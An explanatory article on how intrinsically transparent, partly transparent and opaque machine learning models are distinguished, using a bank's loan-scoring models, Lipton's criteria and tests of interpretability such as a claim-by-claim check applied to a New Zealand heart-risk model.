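# Intrinsically transparent and opaque AI models: how they are told apart and what this means for trust in automated decisions

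## What does it mean for a model to be transparent in itself?

A model is intrinsically transparent if a person can see how it reaches a decision by reading its rules or parameters. For example, a checklist that adds points for late payments and rejects a loan application if the total is too high is transparent because anyone who has the checklist can redo the sum. An opaque model is too complex to understand this way, even with full access to it. People usually rely on a post-hoc explanation of its results, which a separate method produces after the model is finished. In a partly transparent model, a person can read only some of the parts.

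Lenders, hospitals and courts use all these kinds of model to score applicants, patients and defendants. Researchers disagree about whether the readable ones are less accurate, whether people trust them more, and whether people have good reason to.

### One lender, three models

A bank's system for deciding on personal loans is everything that turns an application into a yes or a no: the form, the records the bank looks up, the model that estimates the risk, the cut-off above which the bank refuses, and the loan officer who may overrule the result. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) define algorithmic decision-making systems broadly enough to include language models that write assessments and software agents that carry out whole sequences of decisions.

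The model is one component of the system. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) describes a model as a fixed function that takes an input and, given certain parameters, returns a prediction. For the bank, the input is a list of features such as income, debts and late payments, and the prediction is the chance that the applicant will default. The parameters are the numbers inside the function, such as the weight that a late payment carries. During training, an algorithm goes through past loans whose outcomes the bank knows and adjusts the parameters until the predictions fit those outcomes well. After that the parameters stay fixed, and it makes sense to ask whether a person can read them.

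The simplest model the bank could use is a points score. Here is an invented one:

| Item on the application | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more late payments in the past year | +1 |
| Debt repayments above 40% of income | +1 |
| Credit history shorter than two years | +1 |
| A default in the past five years | +2 |
| Credit history of ten years or more | −1 |

The bank converts the total *s* into a default risk of 1/(1 + e^(3 − *s*)). That gives about 5% at zero points, 12% at one, 27% at two and 50% at three. The bank refuses anyone with two points or more. An applicant with three late payments, repayments at 45% of income and a six-year credit history has two points, so the bank refuses her. With repayments at 38%, she would have one point and get the loan. A reader can check all this by hand, and can see from the table that the model doesn't consider the applicant's job.

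Real models of this kind exist. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a five-item score for the risk that a person will be arrested within three years of release. The items concern age and prior arrests, and totals from −1 to 4 correspond to risks from 11.9% to 95.3%. An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose both the items and the points, though the score looks handmade. RiskSLIM searched whole numbers from −10 to 10 for the points and penalised every extra item. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the American company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, which also adds up weighted features, and that FICO gives interpretability as a reason.

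The bank could instead use a neural network that first predicts a few named concepts, which makes the model partly transparent. An ordinary neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, and the numbers in the middle layers usually correspond to nothing a person can name. In this network, one layer is made to estimate four quantities between 0 and 1 from two years of account transactions: steadiness of income, reliance on short-term credit, burden of existing debt, and saving. A weighted sum of the four then gives the risk. A loan officer can see that a refusal came mostly from a 0.2 for steadiness of income. If she knows that the applicant has just moved from seasonal work to a permanent job, she can change the 0.2 to 0.8 and recompute the risk. But she cannot see how several thousand transactions became 0.2, or whether the number measures steadiness at all rather than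 something that happened to accompany it in the training data.

A bank could score loan applications with an ensemble of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number, and the ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees. If each tree is six questions deep, a single application passes through 3,000 questions, and the ensemble has up to 32,000 possible end points. Every question is in plain terms ("Are repayments above 38% of income?"), and a person can read any one tree in a minute. But the model as a whole is opaque, because each tree accounts for a tiny share of the result and the same feature appears in hundreds of trees, with different thresholds and after different earlier answers.

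So the bank attaches an explanation tool. The tool feeds the ensemble many altered versions of the application, records how the predicted risk changes, and might report that debt added nine percentage points and late payments six. The officer can read this report, but it is an estimate of the model's behaviour, and such estimates can be rough. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested LIME, a popular explanation tool, on a transparent model whose true ranking of features could be computed exactly. LIME's ranking levelled off at a correlation of about 0.63 with the true one, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

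A bank's use of a transparent model does not guarantee that the customer learns anything. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on unifying explanation methods, distinguishes what an analyst can understand about a model from what a recipient can understand of the explanation she is given. It points out that even an intrinsically interpretable model needs its result communicated. A customer who receives only a letter of refusal learns nothing from the bank's use of a points score unless somebody shows her the points table.

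### Complexity and secrecy

Rudin uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for any human to understand and for one that is proprietary. These are different obstacles. A bank could publish a model made of 500 decision trees and still no one would be able to follow it, whereas people could understand a secret points score if they were allowed to see it.

COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions, seems to be a simple model that is kept secret. Experts designed it without a learning algorithm, and Rudin infers from its documentation that it would count as interpretable if its owner released it. This inference has to be tentative because outsiders cannot inspect the formula. COMPAS also uses more than 130 factors, far more than anyone can hold in mind at once, so people might be able to understand each item in a published formula but not the whole.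 Even so, keeping the formula secret does harm, because judges who had it would see at once that the score does not depend on the seriousness of the current crime, which they have to weigh separately. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

For contrast, Rudin prints a complete rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its error rates on the Florida data are similar to those of COMPAS.

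What outsiders can do depends on whether a model is complicated or secret. If a complicated model is public, they know which variables it uses and what form it takes, and they can analyse it piece by piece. If a simple model is secret, they may not be able to submit test cases. Secrecy can also encourage complexity. As Rudin observes, competitors could easily reconstruct a short secret formula, so a firm that relies on secrecy has a reason to make its model complicated.

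Cofone and Strandburg make the same distinction from a legal perspective, between deliberate opacity and technical inscrutability. Those who deliberately keep a system secret usually argue that people would game it or that competitors would copy it. Both arguments are made for New York City's undisclosed school admissions process, which combines priority rules with lottery numbers. Cofone and Strandburg add that inscrutability is also partly a choice. The bank that prefers 500 trees to a points score has chosen a less readable system, and should not be able to present its opacity as unavoidable.

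Openness about data, purpose and testing is also separate from whether a model is transparent in itself. The bank could disclose that it trained the tree ensemble on loans from certain years, that the model predicts default and not profit, and how often it wrongly refuses applicants from different groups. People can use this information without reading any of the trees. Cofone and Strandburg argue that such disclosures are often feasible even for technically unreadable models, and that they create little risk of gaming because applicants have no control over a system's objectives or training data. In the converse case, which gets less attention, a bank makes its model fully transparent by publishing the points table but keeps most of the decision system hidden, including which past borrowers the points came from and how often the score is wrong.

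### Trust, and whether a model deserves it

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, whether they state it or show it in their behaviour. A system is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

Much research on advice from AI separates trust from reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability and reliance as acting on the advice. A loan officer may rely on a score she distrusts because her employer insists. Relying on advice more or less often is also different from relying on it well. Suppose a model is right about 90 applicants in 100. An officer who always follows it gets 90 right. One who is wary of it and overrides ten cases at random gets 82 right on average, because nine of her overrides replace a correct answer with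 a wrong one and only one corrects an error. To get more than 90 right, she has to recognize which of the model's answers are likely to be wrong.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) found that about three quarters of the articles it examined didn't define appropriate trust or a related concept, and that researchers often use "appropriate trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), also a review, still finds gaps in what studies measure. An experimental result about "trust" may therefore rest on a questionnaire or on a count of accepted recommendations.

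People can trust a bad model because trust is a state of the person, and its causes can be unrelated to the model's quality. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted only if it results from trustworthiness, and proposes testing this by changing how trustworthy the model is and checking whether the trust changes too. An officer who likes the points score because its five lines match her own hunches would still like it if the bank had derived the points from faulty records. Her trust is unwarranted, even if the score happens to be good. Lipton similarly observes that a person might feel more at ease with a well-understood model even when the understanding serves no obvious purpose. Readability can thus produce unwarranted trust, as can a brand name or a fluent explanation.

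### From readable rules to explainable AI

Readable models are much older than the debate about them. Rudin traces scoring systems back to a 1928 parole score, which could give a man points if an official considered him a "ne'er do well". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the idea of AI systems that are explainable by design to a 1958 proposal by John McCarthy, one of the field's founders. Early systems that reasoned with explicit rules could print a record of their steps, but users often found it a poor explanation.

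Rudin traces research on readability in machine learning to at least the early 1990s. She cites Robert Holte's 1993 paper on how well very simple rules perform on commonly used datasets, and Yves Kodratoff's 1994 "comprehensibility manifesto". The abbreviation XAI, for explainable AI, followed in 2004. Interest stayed modest while neural networks and large ensembles took over. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) counted publications by year and found that techniques for explaining models caught on widely only from 2017.

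Lipton complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. His 2016 analysis separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what other information a user can get from it. He divided transparency according to whether a person can understand the whole model, its individual parts, or the algorithm that trained it.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, provided large-scale funding through its explainable AI programme, which ran from May 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes eleven teams that developed techniques and another that studied the psychology of explanation. The agency envisaged three strategies: altering neural networks so that they learn more explainable features, building interpretable models, and experimenting on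 a finished model from outside to infer an approximate account of it. However, the survey *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) judged that in practice the programme focused largely on deep learning and on post-hoc explanations of single decisions.

In his 2021 slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*, DARPA's Matt Turek reported user studies with 12,700 participants. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for the help to matter. Gunning and Aha's evaluation plan compared systems with full, partial or no explanations, along with an ordinary unexplained system. Those comparisons test the effect of explanations, but they don't show whether people do better with a model they can read directly.

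Rudin argued, first at a workshop in 2018 and then in a paper whose final version appeared in 2019, that researchers should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable ones instead. One of her reasons was that an explanation that is a separate model cannot match the original everywhere. Her examples came mostly from tables of meaningful features, such as the details in a loan application. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that designers once achieved transparency by construction mainly in small, simple models and now attempt it in language models.

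### Rival vocabularies

The field never did settle its terms. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), for one, writes "glassbox" and gives as examples linear regression, decision trees and additive models, which add up separate contributions, each usually from one feature. The commonest equivalents are these:

| Term | Other names | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsically transparent model | interpretable, white-box, glass-box | A model type is no guarantee: a tree with thousands of branches is hard to read |
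| Partly transparent model | no settled name | Rudin speaks of a spectrum between full transparency and light constraints |
| Opaque model | black box | Rudin also applies "black box" to simple models that are secret |
| Post-hoc explanation | explanation, post-hoc interpretability | DARPA's "explainable AI" covers readable models too |

The terms "interpretability" and "explainability" cause the most confusion because researchers define them differently. Rudin calls a model interpretable if it is readable by design, and uses "explainable machine learning" to mean adding a second model to a black box. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one, anything a model does to clarify its workings for a given audience. Gambhir and colleagues use interpretability to refer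 to a model's structure and explainability to refer to its connection to scientific knowledge, and hold that researchers can pursue either by design or afterwards. A physicist and a credit regulator who both ask for an "explainable" model may therefore want quite different things.

"Algorithmic transparency" also has two meanings. Lipton uses it to mean that people understand the training procedure well enough to know, for example, that it will reach a unique solution. Legal writers such as Cofone and Strandburg use it to mean disclosure by whoever runs the system. A bank could largely provide that disclosure even if nobody could understand any of its models.

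## Which criteria separate transparent, partly transparent and opaque models?

Most attempts to sort models by transparency start from the three criteria that Lipton set out in 2016. Simulatability concerns the whole model, decomposability concerns its parts, and algorithmic transparency concerns its training. A model can meet one criterion while failing another.

### Lipton's three criteria

A model is simulatable if a person can use the input and the parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. The bank's points score meets this criterion, but a logistic regression with 10,000 features does not, because 10,000 multiplications for one applicant would take a person too long, even though each is easy. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but he expects the disagreement to span only several orders of magnitude because human capacity is so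 limited.

The criterion is also ambiguous about whether a person must be able to follow the whole model or only a single calculation. A bank's decision tree can contain 1,023 questions although any one applicant passes through only ten. Someone checking a single refusal has to follow only those ten, but someone who wants to know what sort of person the bank refuses has to understand all 1,023. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the length of the calculation.

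A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can state. A decision tree meets this criterion if its conditions are in plain terms, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. A points score whose items are anonymous blends of account data ("component 3 above 0.7") is not decomposable, even though anyone could add up the points.

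Lipton's criterion of algorithmic transparency concerns training. Linear models meet it because people understand how the error changes as the parameters change and can prove in advance that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data. A bank that retrains a logistic regression every month can therefore rely on getting a single solution each time. Deep neural networks fail this criterion. Their training methods work very well in practice, but Lipton pointed out that nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

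Lipton used these criteria to argue against calling whole families of models interpretable. A deep tree, an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with a very large number of features can be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a person with a calculator can run a network with two inputs, three hidden nodes and one output in a few minutes, because it has only 13 parameters, whereas nobody could absorb a tree with 2,000 end points. Linear models can also become hard to interpret, since they often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy that a network gets from nearly raw data. In such cases, choosing between the two kinds of model involves a trade-off between algorithmic transparency and decomposability.

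### From criteria to levels

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues turned the three criteria into levels, each of which contains the one below. In their scheme, a simulatable model is also decomposable, and a decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. They then sorted eleven families of models. Six of them can be transparent at some level:

| Family | How it predicts | What pushes it down the levels |
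|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic regression | Adds up weighted features | Many features, or interactions between them |
| Decision trees | Follows a path of questions | Size, and complicated relations between features |
| Nearest neighbours | Looks up what happened in the most similar past cases | Many neighbours or features, or a complicated measure of similarity |
| Rule-based models | Applies if-then rules | Too many rules, or too many conditions in each |
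| Additive models | Adds up one curve for each feature | Complicated interactions |
| Bayesian models | Links variables, such as diseases and symptoms, by probabilities | Too many linked variables |

A small decision tree with understandable features is simulatable. If it grows until no one can work through all of it, it is only decomposable. If it grows further and its features combine in complicated ways, it is only algorithmically transparent, because people need mathematical tools to analyse it.

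The other five families are tree ensembles, support vector machines (which classify a new case using a boundary fitted between two groups of past cases) and three types of multi-layer neural network. None is transparent at any level, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues prescribe post-hoc explanations for all five.

### Where the nesting breaks

The scheme depends on a different definition of algorithmic transparency from Lipton's. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define it mainly as the user's ability to understand how the finished model gets from any input to its output, and they require that the model be open to full mathematical analysis. They also mention the well-understood error surface of linear models, which concerns training, so their definition partly overlaps with Lipton's. The nesting makes sense if algorithmic transparency concerns the finished model, because a person who can work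 through every calculation knows how the output comes about.

Under Lipton's definition, a model can be simulatable without being algorithmically transparent, and a tiny neural network is an example. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people worksheets for running three models by hand, one of them a network with a hidden layer of three nodes. Among the 930 participants whose answers counted, 60% got the network's yes-or-no output right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The success was modest, and some people needed more than half an hour, but it suggests that a small enough network can be simulatable. Its small size does not guarantee that training will find a unique solution, which Lipton's definition of algorithmic transparency requires.

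The same experiment weakens the link between simulatability and decomposability. The researchers invented the data and gave the inputs meaningless names (*a*, *b* and so on), yet 77% of participants ran the decision tree correctly. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring readable features for simulatability as well as decomposability, so in their scheme a simulatable model is decomposable by definition.

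Slack and colleagues also asked participants how the output would change if an input changed slightly, without giving them a blank worksheet for recalculating it. For the tree, 77% were right, compared with 62% for a logistic regression and 54% for the network, and the network result was indistinguishable from guessing. People could work through the network's arithmetic without learning how it would respond to a different case, so simulatability in the literal sense is a weak guarantee of understanding.

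Finding the best possible decision tree is computationally hard, so most software builds trees greedily, as Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. It picks the best question for the top of the tree, then for each branch, and never revises an earlier choice. On one standard test problem, the greedy method CART produced a tree with 16 end points that was right on 69% of new cases, while an optimising method called GOSDT found one with nine end points that was right on 73%. With a greedy tree alone, there is no way to know how much better a tree could have been. Greedy training is therefore algorithmically transparent if that only requires each step to be easy to follow, but not if it also requires a guarantee of the result's quality.

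*A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (Yeo, van der Heever and colleagues, 2023) cites Barredo Arrieta and colleagues for the levels but reverses their order, so that every algorithmically transparent model is also decomposable and simulatable. This would make the logistic regression with 10,000 features simulatable. Treating the criteria as three separate checks is safer.

### Sorting by family

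Models in the six transparent families count as transparent only if they are small enough and use readable features, so knowing a model's family is not enough to classify it. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) compared trees limited to four levels of questions with trees allowed up to 20. The deeper trees gave explanations with well over the five to nine items that the paper takes as the limit of human understanding, and they were also less accurate in these tests.

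Some models in the five opaque families also meet the criteria for transparency. The bank's points score is a tree ensemble, since each of its five items is a tree with a single question ("Two or more late payments in the past year?") and the score adds up their outputs. A linear support vector machine is a weighted sum of features, as readable as a logistic regression. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues themselves count a neural network with a single neuron as simulatable, and *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) describes an attempt to make a neural network fully interpretable by constraining it.

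Researchers still sort models by family, partly because it is convenient. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen methods and assigned one of Lipton's criteria to each as the main reason for calling it interpretable. They list trees as simulatable, linear and additive models as decomposable, and nearest neighbours as algorithmically transparent. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues class nearest neighbours as transparent at all three levels if the features and the measure of similarity are simple enough. The two classifications are hard to reconcile without knowing which nearest-neighbour model each refers to.

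### Constraints on a model's form

Rudin rejects a general definition altogether. She holds that interpretability differs from one domain to another, and that an interpretable model is usually one whose form obeys constraints that make it useful to someone or fit what people know about the subject. Three common constraints are easy to state for the bank:

- Sparsity limits the number of items, for example to five lines in a points table.
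- Additivity makes each feature contribute separately, so that a high debt adds the same amount to the score whatever the applicant's payment history.
- Monotonicity forces the output to move in one direction, so that an extra late payment can never lower the estimated risk.

These constraints produce a spectrum from fully transparent models, in which people understand how all the variables jointly determine the result, to lightly constrained ones. For example, if the bank imposed monotonicity on its ensemble of 500 trees, the loan officer would know that late payments never help an applicant, but she still could not tell how the ensemble reached any particular score.

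Rudin, Chen and colleagues express the search for such a model as a formula. Training looks for the model that minimises

average error + *C* × interpretability penalty

while obeying any hard constraints. For a decision tree, the penalty can be the number of end points. Suppose that *C* is 0.01, so that each additional end point has to remove at least one percentage point of error to be worth having. A tree with eight end points and an error of 20% scores 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28. One with 30 end points and an error of 15% scores 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45, so training prefers the smaller tree. A lower *C* could reverse the choice.

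What belongs in the penalty depends on the domain. Sparsity makes sense for a loan application because people can handle only about seven items at once, but a model that recognised animals from three or four pixels would not help anyone understand its decisions. For images, Rudin and colleagues prefer networks that compare parts of a picture with known examples. Even in lending, a smaller model is not always clearer. People tend to resist very simple explanations of complicated things, and Rudin and colleagues suggest that a lender might do better with several small models, one for the length of the credit history and another for past defaults, whose results feed into a larger one.

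This approach fits real projects better than a list of model families. In their own work, Rudin and colleagues build many models that satisfy the known constraints, let experts in the field choose among them, and use the experts' reasons to refine the definition. However, the approach supplies no general cut-off, so a developer can truthfully say that a model meets an interpretability constraint even when the constraint is very light. Rudin and colleagues do distinguish models whose full calculations people can understand from those where people can understand only some of the calculations, or only the predictions. For data in tables, they generally prefer the fully interpretable kind.

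### Counting parameters

A single number for transparency would allow comparisons between any two models. In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) proposed one called decision complexity, the minimum number of parameters a trained model needs to make a prediction for a new case. For a tree, they count all the questions and end points, so a full tree with three levels of questions scores 7 + 8 = 15. For a logistic regression they count the features, for a neural network the connections, and for nearest neighbours all the past cases, since the model compares the new case with each of them.

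They applied the measure to a dataset of 6,172 defendants, the same Florida data that researchers use to study COMPAS:

| Model | Decision complexity | Jo and colleagues' own rating of simulatability |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | Medium-high |
| Full tree, three levels | 15 | High |
| Neural network, 100 hidden nodes | 700 | Low |
| Tree grown greedily | 779 | Medium |
| Nearest neighbours | 4,629 | Medium-low |
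| Ensemble of 100 trees | 59,126 | Low |

The measure separates the small models from the ensemble but is unreliable for the models in between. The neural network scores as simpler than the greedy tree, although Jo and colleagues judge the tree easier to simulate. On a German credit dataset the order reverses, with scores of 329 for the tree and 2,100 for the network.

One reason is that the count for a tree includes every question, although a given person passes through only a few. Another is that the figure for nearest neighbours is the number of people in the training data, so adding another year of loans would make the bank's model more "complex" without changing how it works. The measure also doesn't reflect meaning, so five anonymous components count the same as income, debt and three other things that a borrower would recognise.

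Slack and colleagues count only the operations a model carries out for a particular input, so unused branches do not add to the total. In their example, a tree needs 17 operations for an input that stops at the fifth level and 32 for one that reaches the tenth. In their experiment, people took longer as the count rose. Their accuracy clearly fell for trees but showed no clear trend within the other two types of model. Billa and colleagues conclude that interpretability cannot be compared consistently and objectively across classes of model, and they use measures such as tree size only within a class. Formal tests, such as the one in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025), start from whether people can explain a model's parts and how those parts combine.

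### Four models and two readers

The criteria are easier to judge when applied to particular models. The comparison assumes that all the features are readable and that a statistician and a loan applicant each have the complete model, a calculator and half an hour. The nearest-neighbour model compares the applicant with 10,000 past borrowers on five features and predicts from the five most similar. The deep tree has up to 30 levels of questions and 2,000 end points. The classifications are judgements, and the statistician's column comes first because it is easier to settle.

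| Model | Decision complexity | For a statistician | For a loan applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth 3 | 15 | Transparent | Transparent, if she can read the diagram |
| Tree of depth 30 | 3,999 | Partly transparent: she can follow any one decision but not the whole tree | Mostly opaque: she can check the facts on her own path but will struggle to see what mattered |
| Nearest neighbours, five features | 10,000 | Partly transparent: she understands the procedure and can check the five matches, but cannot search all the loans by hand | Partly transparent: she can compare herself with the five borrowers, but not tell why the model chose them |
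| Ensemble of 500 trees, each of depth 6 | 63,500 | Opaque | Opaque |

The tree of depth 30 is hard to classify. It fails Lipton's criterion for the whole model but passes the version based on the length of the calculation, since a person can answer 30 plain questions in a few minutes. "Partly transparent" is a fair label because people can understand the tree's predictions but not the whole model, a case that Rudin and colleagues count as partial. The label doesn't fit the ensemble, although its questions are just as plain, because a single decision runs through 3,000 of them.

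The nearest-neighbours method is hard to classify for a different reason. The statistician can write it down in two lines, but she learns little from it about the pattern in the bank's decisions. The model contains no statement such as "late payments raise the risk", so she would have to test many invented applicants to find out whether they do.

Even the depth-3 tree may not be transparent to both readers. *EUCA* (2021), a study of how people without technical training respond to different forms of explanation, showed participants a tree with only two features and two levels. One participant considered decision trees the most logical form. Another found the tree "more like a program", and a third said it would be hard to explain to family. A participant looking at house prices wanted to see only the branch that applied to the house in question. A few interview remarks can't establish how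 common the difficulty is, but they show that a model most researchers would call transparent can still be hard for some of its intended users to understand.

### Does transparency belong to the model or to its reader?

Gambhir and colleagues hold that interpretability depends mainly on a model's structure and less on the values of its parameters. This view explains why one can say something useful about points scores before seeing a particular one. But the values can matter a great deal. A linear model with 1,000 weights becomes a five-item score if training sets 995 of them to zero, but if most weights stay nonzero, the model is too long for anyone to read.

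On the philosophers' side of the argument, *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) reports Zhou and Danks's view that interpretability depends on whether the model is meant for engineers, users or the people it affects, since each group has its own goals. They therefore hold that it is not intrinsic to a model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, whose definition of explainability already refers to an audience, allow that a logistic regression may need additional visual explanations for non-experts, although they list such models as needing no post-hoc analysis in their table of model families. They cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when results were given as probabilities, and in 46% when they were given as natural frequencies ("27 out of 100 applicants").

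Researchers who apply Lipton's criteria often mention in passing who must be able to understand the model. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026), for example, requires that a biologist be able to carry out the computation for a single example in reasonable time. A biologist would also understand why a tree splits on a particular DNA pattern, which would mean nothing to a loan applicant.

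Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, show how the two views fit together. They begin by specifying the reader, who may be an expert, a group of people or even another AI system. Their worked example is a reader with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, for whom a model must meet three conditions:

- The model and the reader mean the same thing by each concept.
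- Once the values of the concepts are fixed, nothing else can change the prediction.
- The model combines concepts only in ways that the reader can work through.

For a loan officer, the bank's points score meets all three conditions. The bank's network that first estimates how steady an income is could fail the first, because it might rate an income as unsteady when the officer would not. Barbiero and colleagues can treat each condition as a mathematical property of the model and measure how far the model departs from it, though different readers need different conditions.

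Transparency therefore depends on the reader, but it is not a matter of taste, just as whether a person can reach a shelf depends on the heights of both, which can be measured. No applicant, officer or statistician can follow the tree ensemble's 3,000 questions for every decision, so it makes sense to call the ensemble opaque without specifying a reader.

Readers also differ in what they want to know, and this can matter more than their skill. Yeo and colleagues point out that a rejected credit card applicant wants the reason for the rejection, while regulators want to understand how the whole system works and how the lender designed it. They report a study in which supervisory authorities considered every type of information about a system relevant, while banks considered only some of it necessary. The tree of depth 30 could show an applicant the exact conditions that led to her refusal,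 but a regulator reading it might still be unable to tell which applicants the bank rejects overall.

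## Can a model's transparency be tested or proved?

Calling a tree with 30 levels of questions "partly transparent" is a judgement, and a regulator who must approve or reject a lender's model may want a more objective standard. Barbiero and colleagues describe the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question, but researchers have proposed tests. One requires the developer to write an explanation that other people can check piece by piece. Another ranks classes of models by how much computing it takes to answer questions about their decisions.

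### A checkable claim for every part

In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Mike Merry, Pat Riddle and Jim Warren of the University of Auckland proposed a written test for whether a model is explainable. They complain that the usual standard is "we know it when we see it", which nobody can audit.

Their test treats a model as a diagram of simple operations, with arrows showing which results feed into which. The developer divides the diagram into parts, makes a claim about what each part does, and gives evidence for it. For the bank's points score, one claim is that a default in the past five years adds two points, and the evidence is the 2 in the table. For a more complicated part, the evidence could be a mathematical derivation, or an experiment in which the developer removes the part and records how the predictions change. The developer then makes claims about how the parts combine, until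 one claim covers the whole model. A model passes if valid claims cover every part and every combination.

Evidence of transparency concerns only the model's behaviour. A credit-scoring model that raised applicants' scores for paying late could pass a transparency test, because a model can be fully explainable and still wrong about the world.

A regression with five variables passes easily. Each variable gets a claim such as "one more late payment adds 0.4", and the claim about the combination is that the five contributions are added together, which a person can grasp. With 10,000 variables, the separate claims are just as easy to write, but the combination is harder to explain. The developer could say that all 10,000 contributions are added together, but the reader would learn only that the model is linear. She could instead sort the variables into groups, such as demographics and laboratory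 results, and explain each group before combining them. That works if meaningful groups exist, but automatically generated variables may not form any. Merry and colleagues therefore think that a model with 10,000 variables most likely fails, though they allow for exceptions.

Merry and colleagues judge decision trees more leniently. Each path through a tree gets a claim of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this", and the paths are easy to combine because exactly one applies to any case. But knowing that exactly one path applies in a tree with 2,000 end points is hardly more informative than knowing that everything adds up in a model with 10,000 variables. Merry and colleagues accept that a developer may be unable to state a sensible claim for some path, but they set no limit on the number of paths.

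Dense neural networks fail at an earlier stage. A network with four inputs, two layers of 16 nodes and one output has 64 + 256 + 16 = 336 connections. Because every node connects to every node in the next layer, nothing indicates where one part ends and another begins. A developer who treated every subset of connections as a possible part would have to test 2^336 subsets, or about 10^101. A sparse network is more promising, because a node that connects to only three of the 16 nodes in the next layer suggests a boundary.

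This argument depends more on the network's lack of natural boundaries between parts than on its huge number of subsets of connections. The regression with 10,000 variables has far more subsets, but it divides naturally into one part per variable. A failed search for meaningful parts also doesn't prove that a network has none. Merry and colleagues offer their criterion as sufficient but not necessary, so a regulator could use it to accept a model that meets it, but not to prove that a model that fails it is opaque.

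### The PREDICT heart-risk model

Merry and colleagues tried the test on PREDICT, which about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. Its developers fitted it to the records of 401,752 patients, among whom there were 15,386 cardiovascular events. It has twelve predictors, such as age, smoking and blood pressure, and three interactions, in which one predictor changes the effect of another. The formula is

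risk = 1 − *S*^(e^*η*)

where *η* is the sum of the patient's contributions and *S* is the chance that a reference patient of the same sex goes five years without an event. For women *S* is 0.9832, so a woman with *η* = 0 has a risk of 1.7%. If she smokes but is otherwise the same, e^*η* is 1.86 and her risk is 3.1%.

The explanation contains 17 claims. Twelve cover the predictors, for example that each additional year of age raises the risk by about 7–8%. Four explain how the predictors combine within groups such as demographics and treatments, and one explains how the groups combine. The groups are supposed to simply add up, but age, which is in one group, changes the effect of diabetes, which is in another. Merry and colleagues count the whole interaction as part of the diabetes claim, which gives diabetes a hazard ratio for women of about 2.0 at age 40 and 1.4 at age 70. This doesn't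 change the total, but the claim that the groups simply add up depends on assigning the interaction to one group.

One of the twelve claims about predictors is wrong. It puts the risk of ex-smokers 15–25% above that of people who have never smoked, but the evidence printed below it gives 9% for women and 8% for men. Generative AI drafted the explanation, and Merry and colleagues missed the error when they checked the draft by hand against the original publications, which is the kind of review the test depends on. Their rule requires every claim to be valid, so the published explanation does not pass until somebody corrects this one. The format does make the mistake easy to find, because it puts the evidence next to the claim.

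The time needed to produce such an explanation is uncertain. Merry and colleagues spent about two hours refining the AI's draft, but their paper has an unfilled placeholder for the hours they spent on close checking.

The test also depends on its audience. The intended readers must accept the kind of evidence offered, and the claims must be in language they understand. For PREDICT, those readers are academics who work with predictive models, and a patient might need different claims. The test still requires judgement, but it splits one large question about the model into many small ones, and people can settle some of these by looking up a number.

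An experiment with a fixed tolerance depends less on the audience's judgment. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines inherent interpretability partly by whether a model's explanations predict the effects of changes. Suppose an explanation implies that masking one word in the input will lower the model's score for a particular next word by 0.8. If the score falls by 0.9 and the tolerance is 0.2, the explanation passes for that change. The definition also requires the explanation to refer to quantities that the model uses to compute its output, which excludes explanations based on a separate model built afterwards to imitate it. Someone still has to choose the tolerance and which changes to try.

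### Three questions about one refusal

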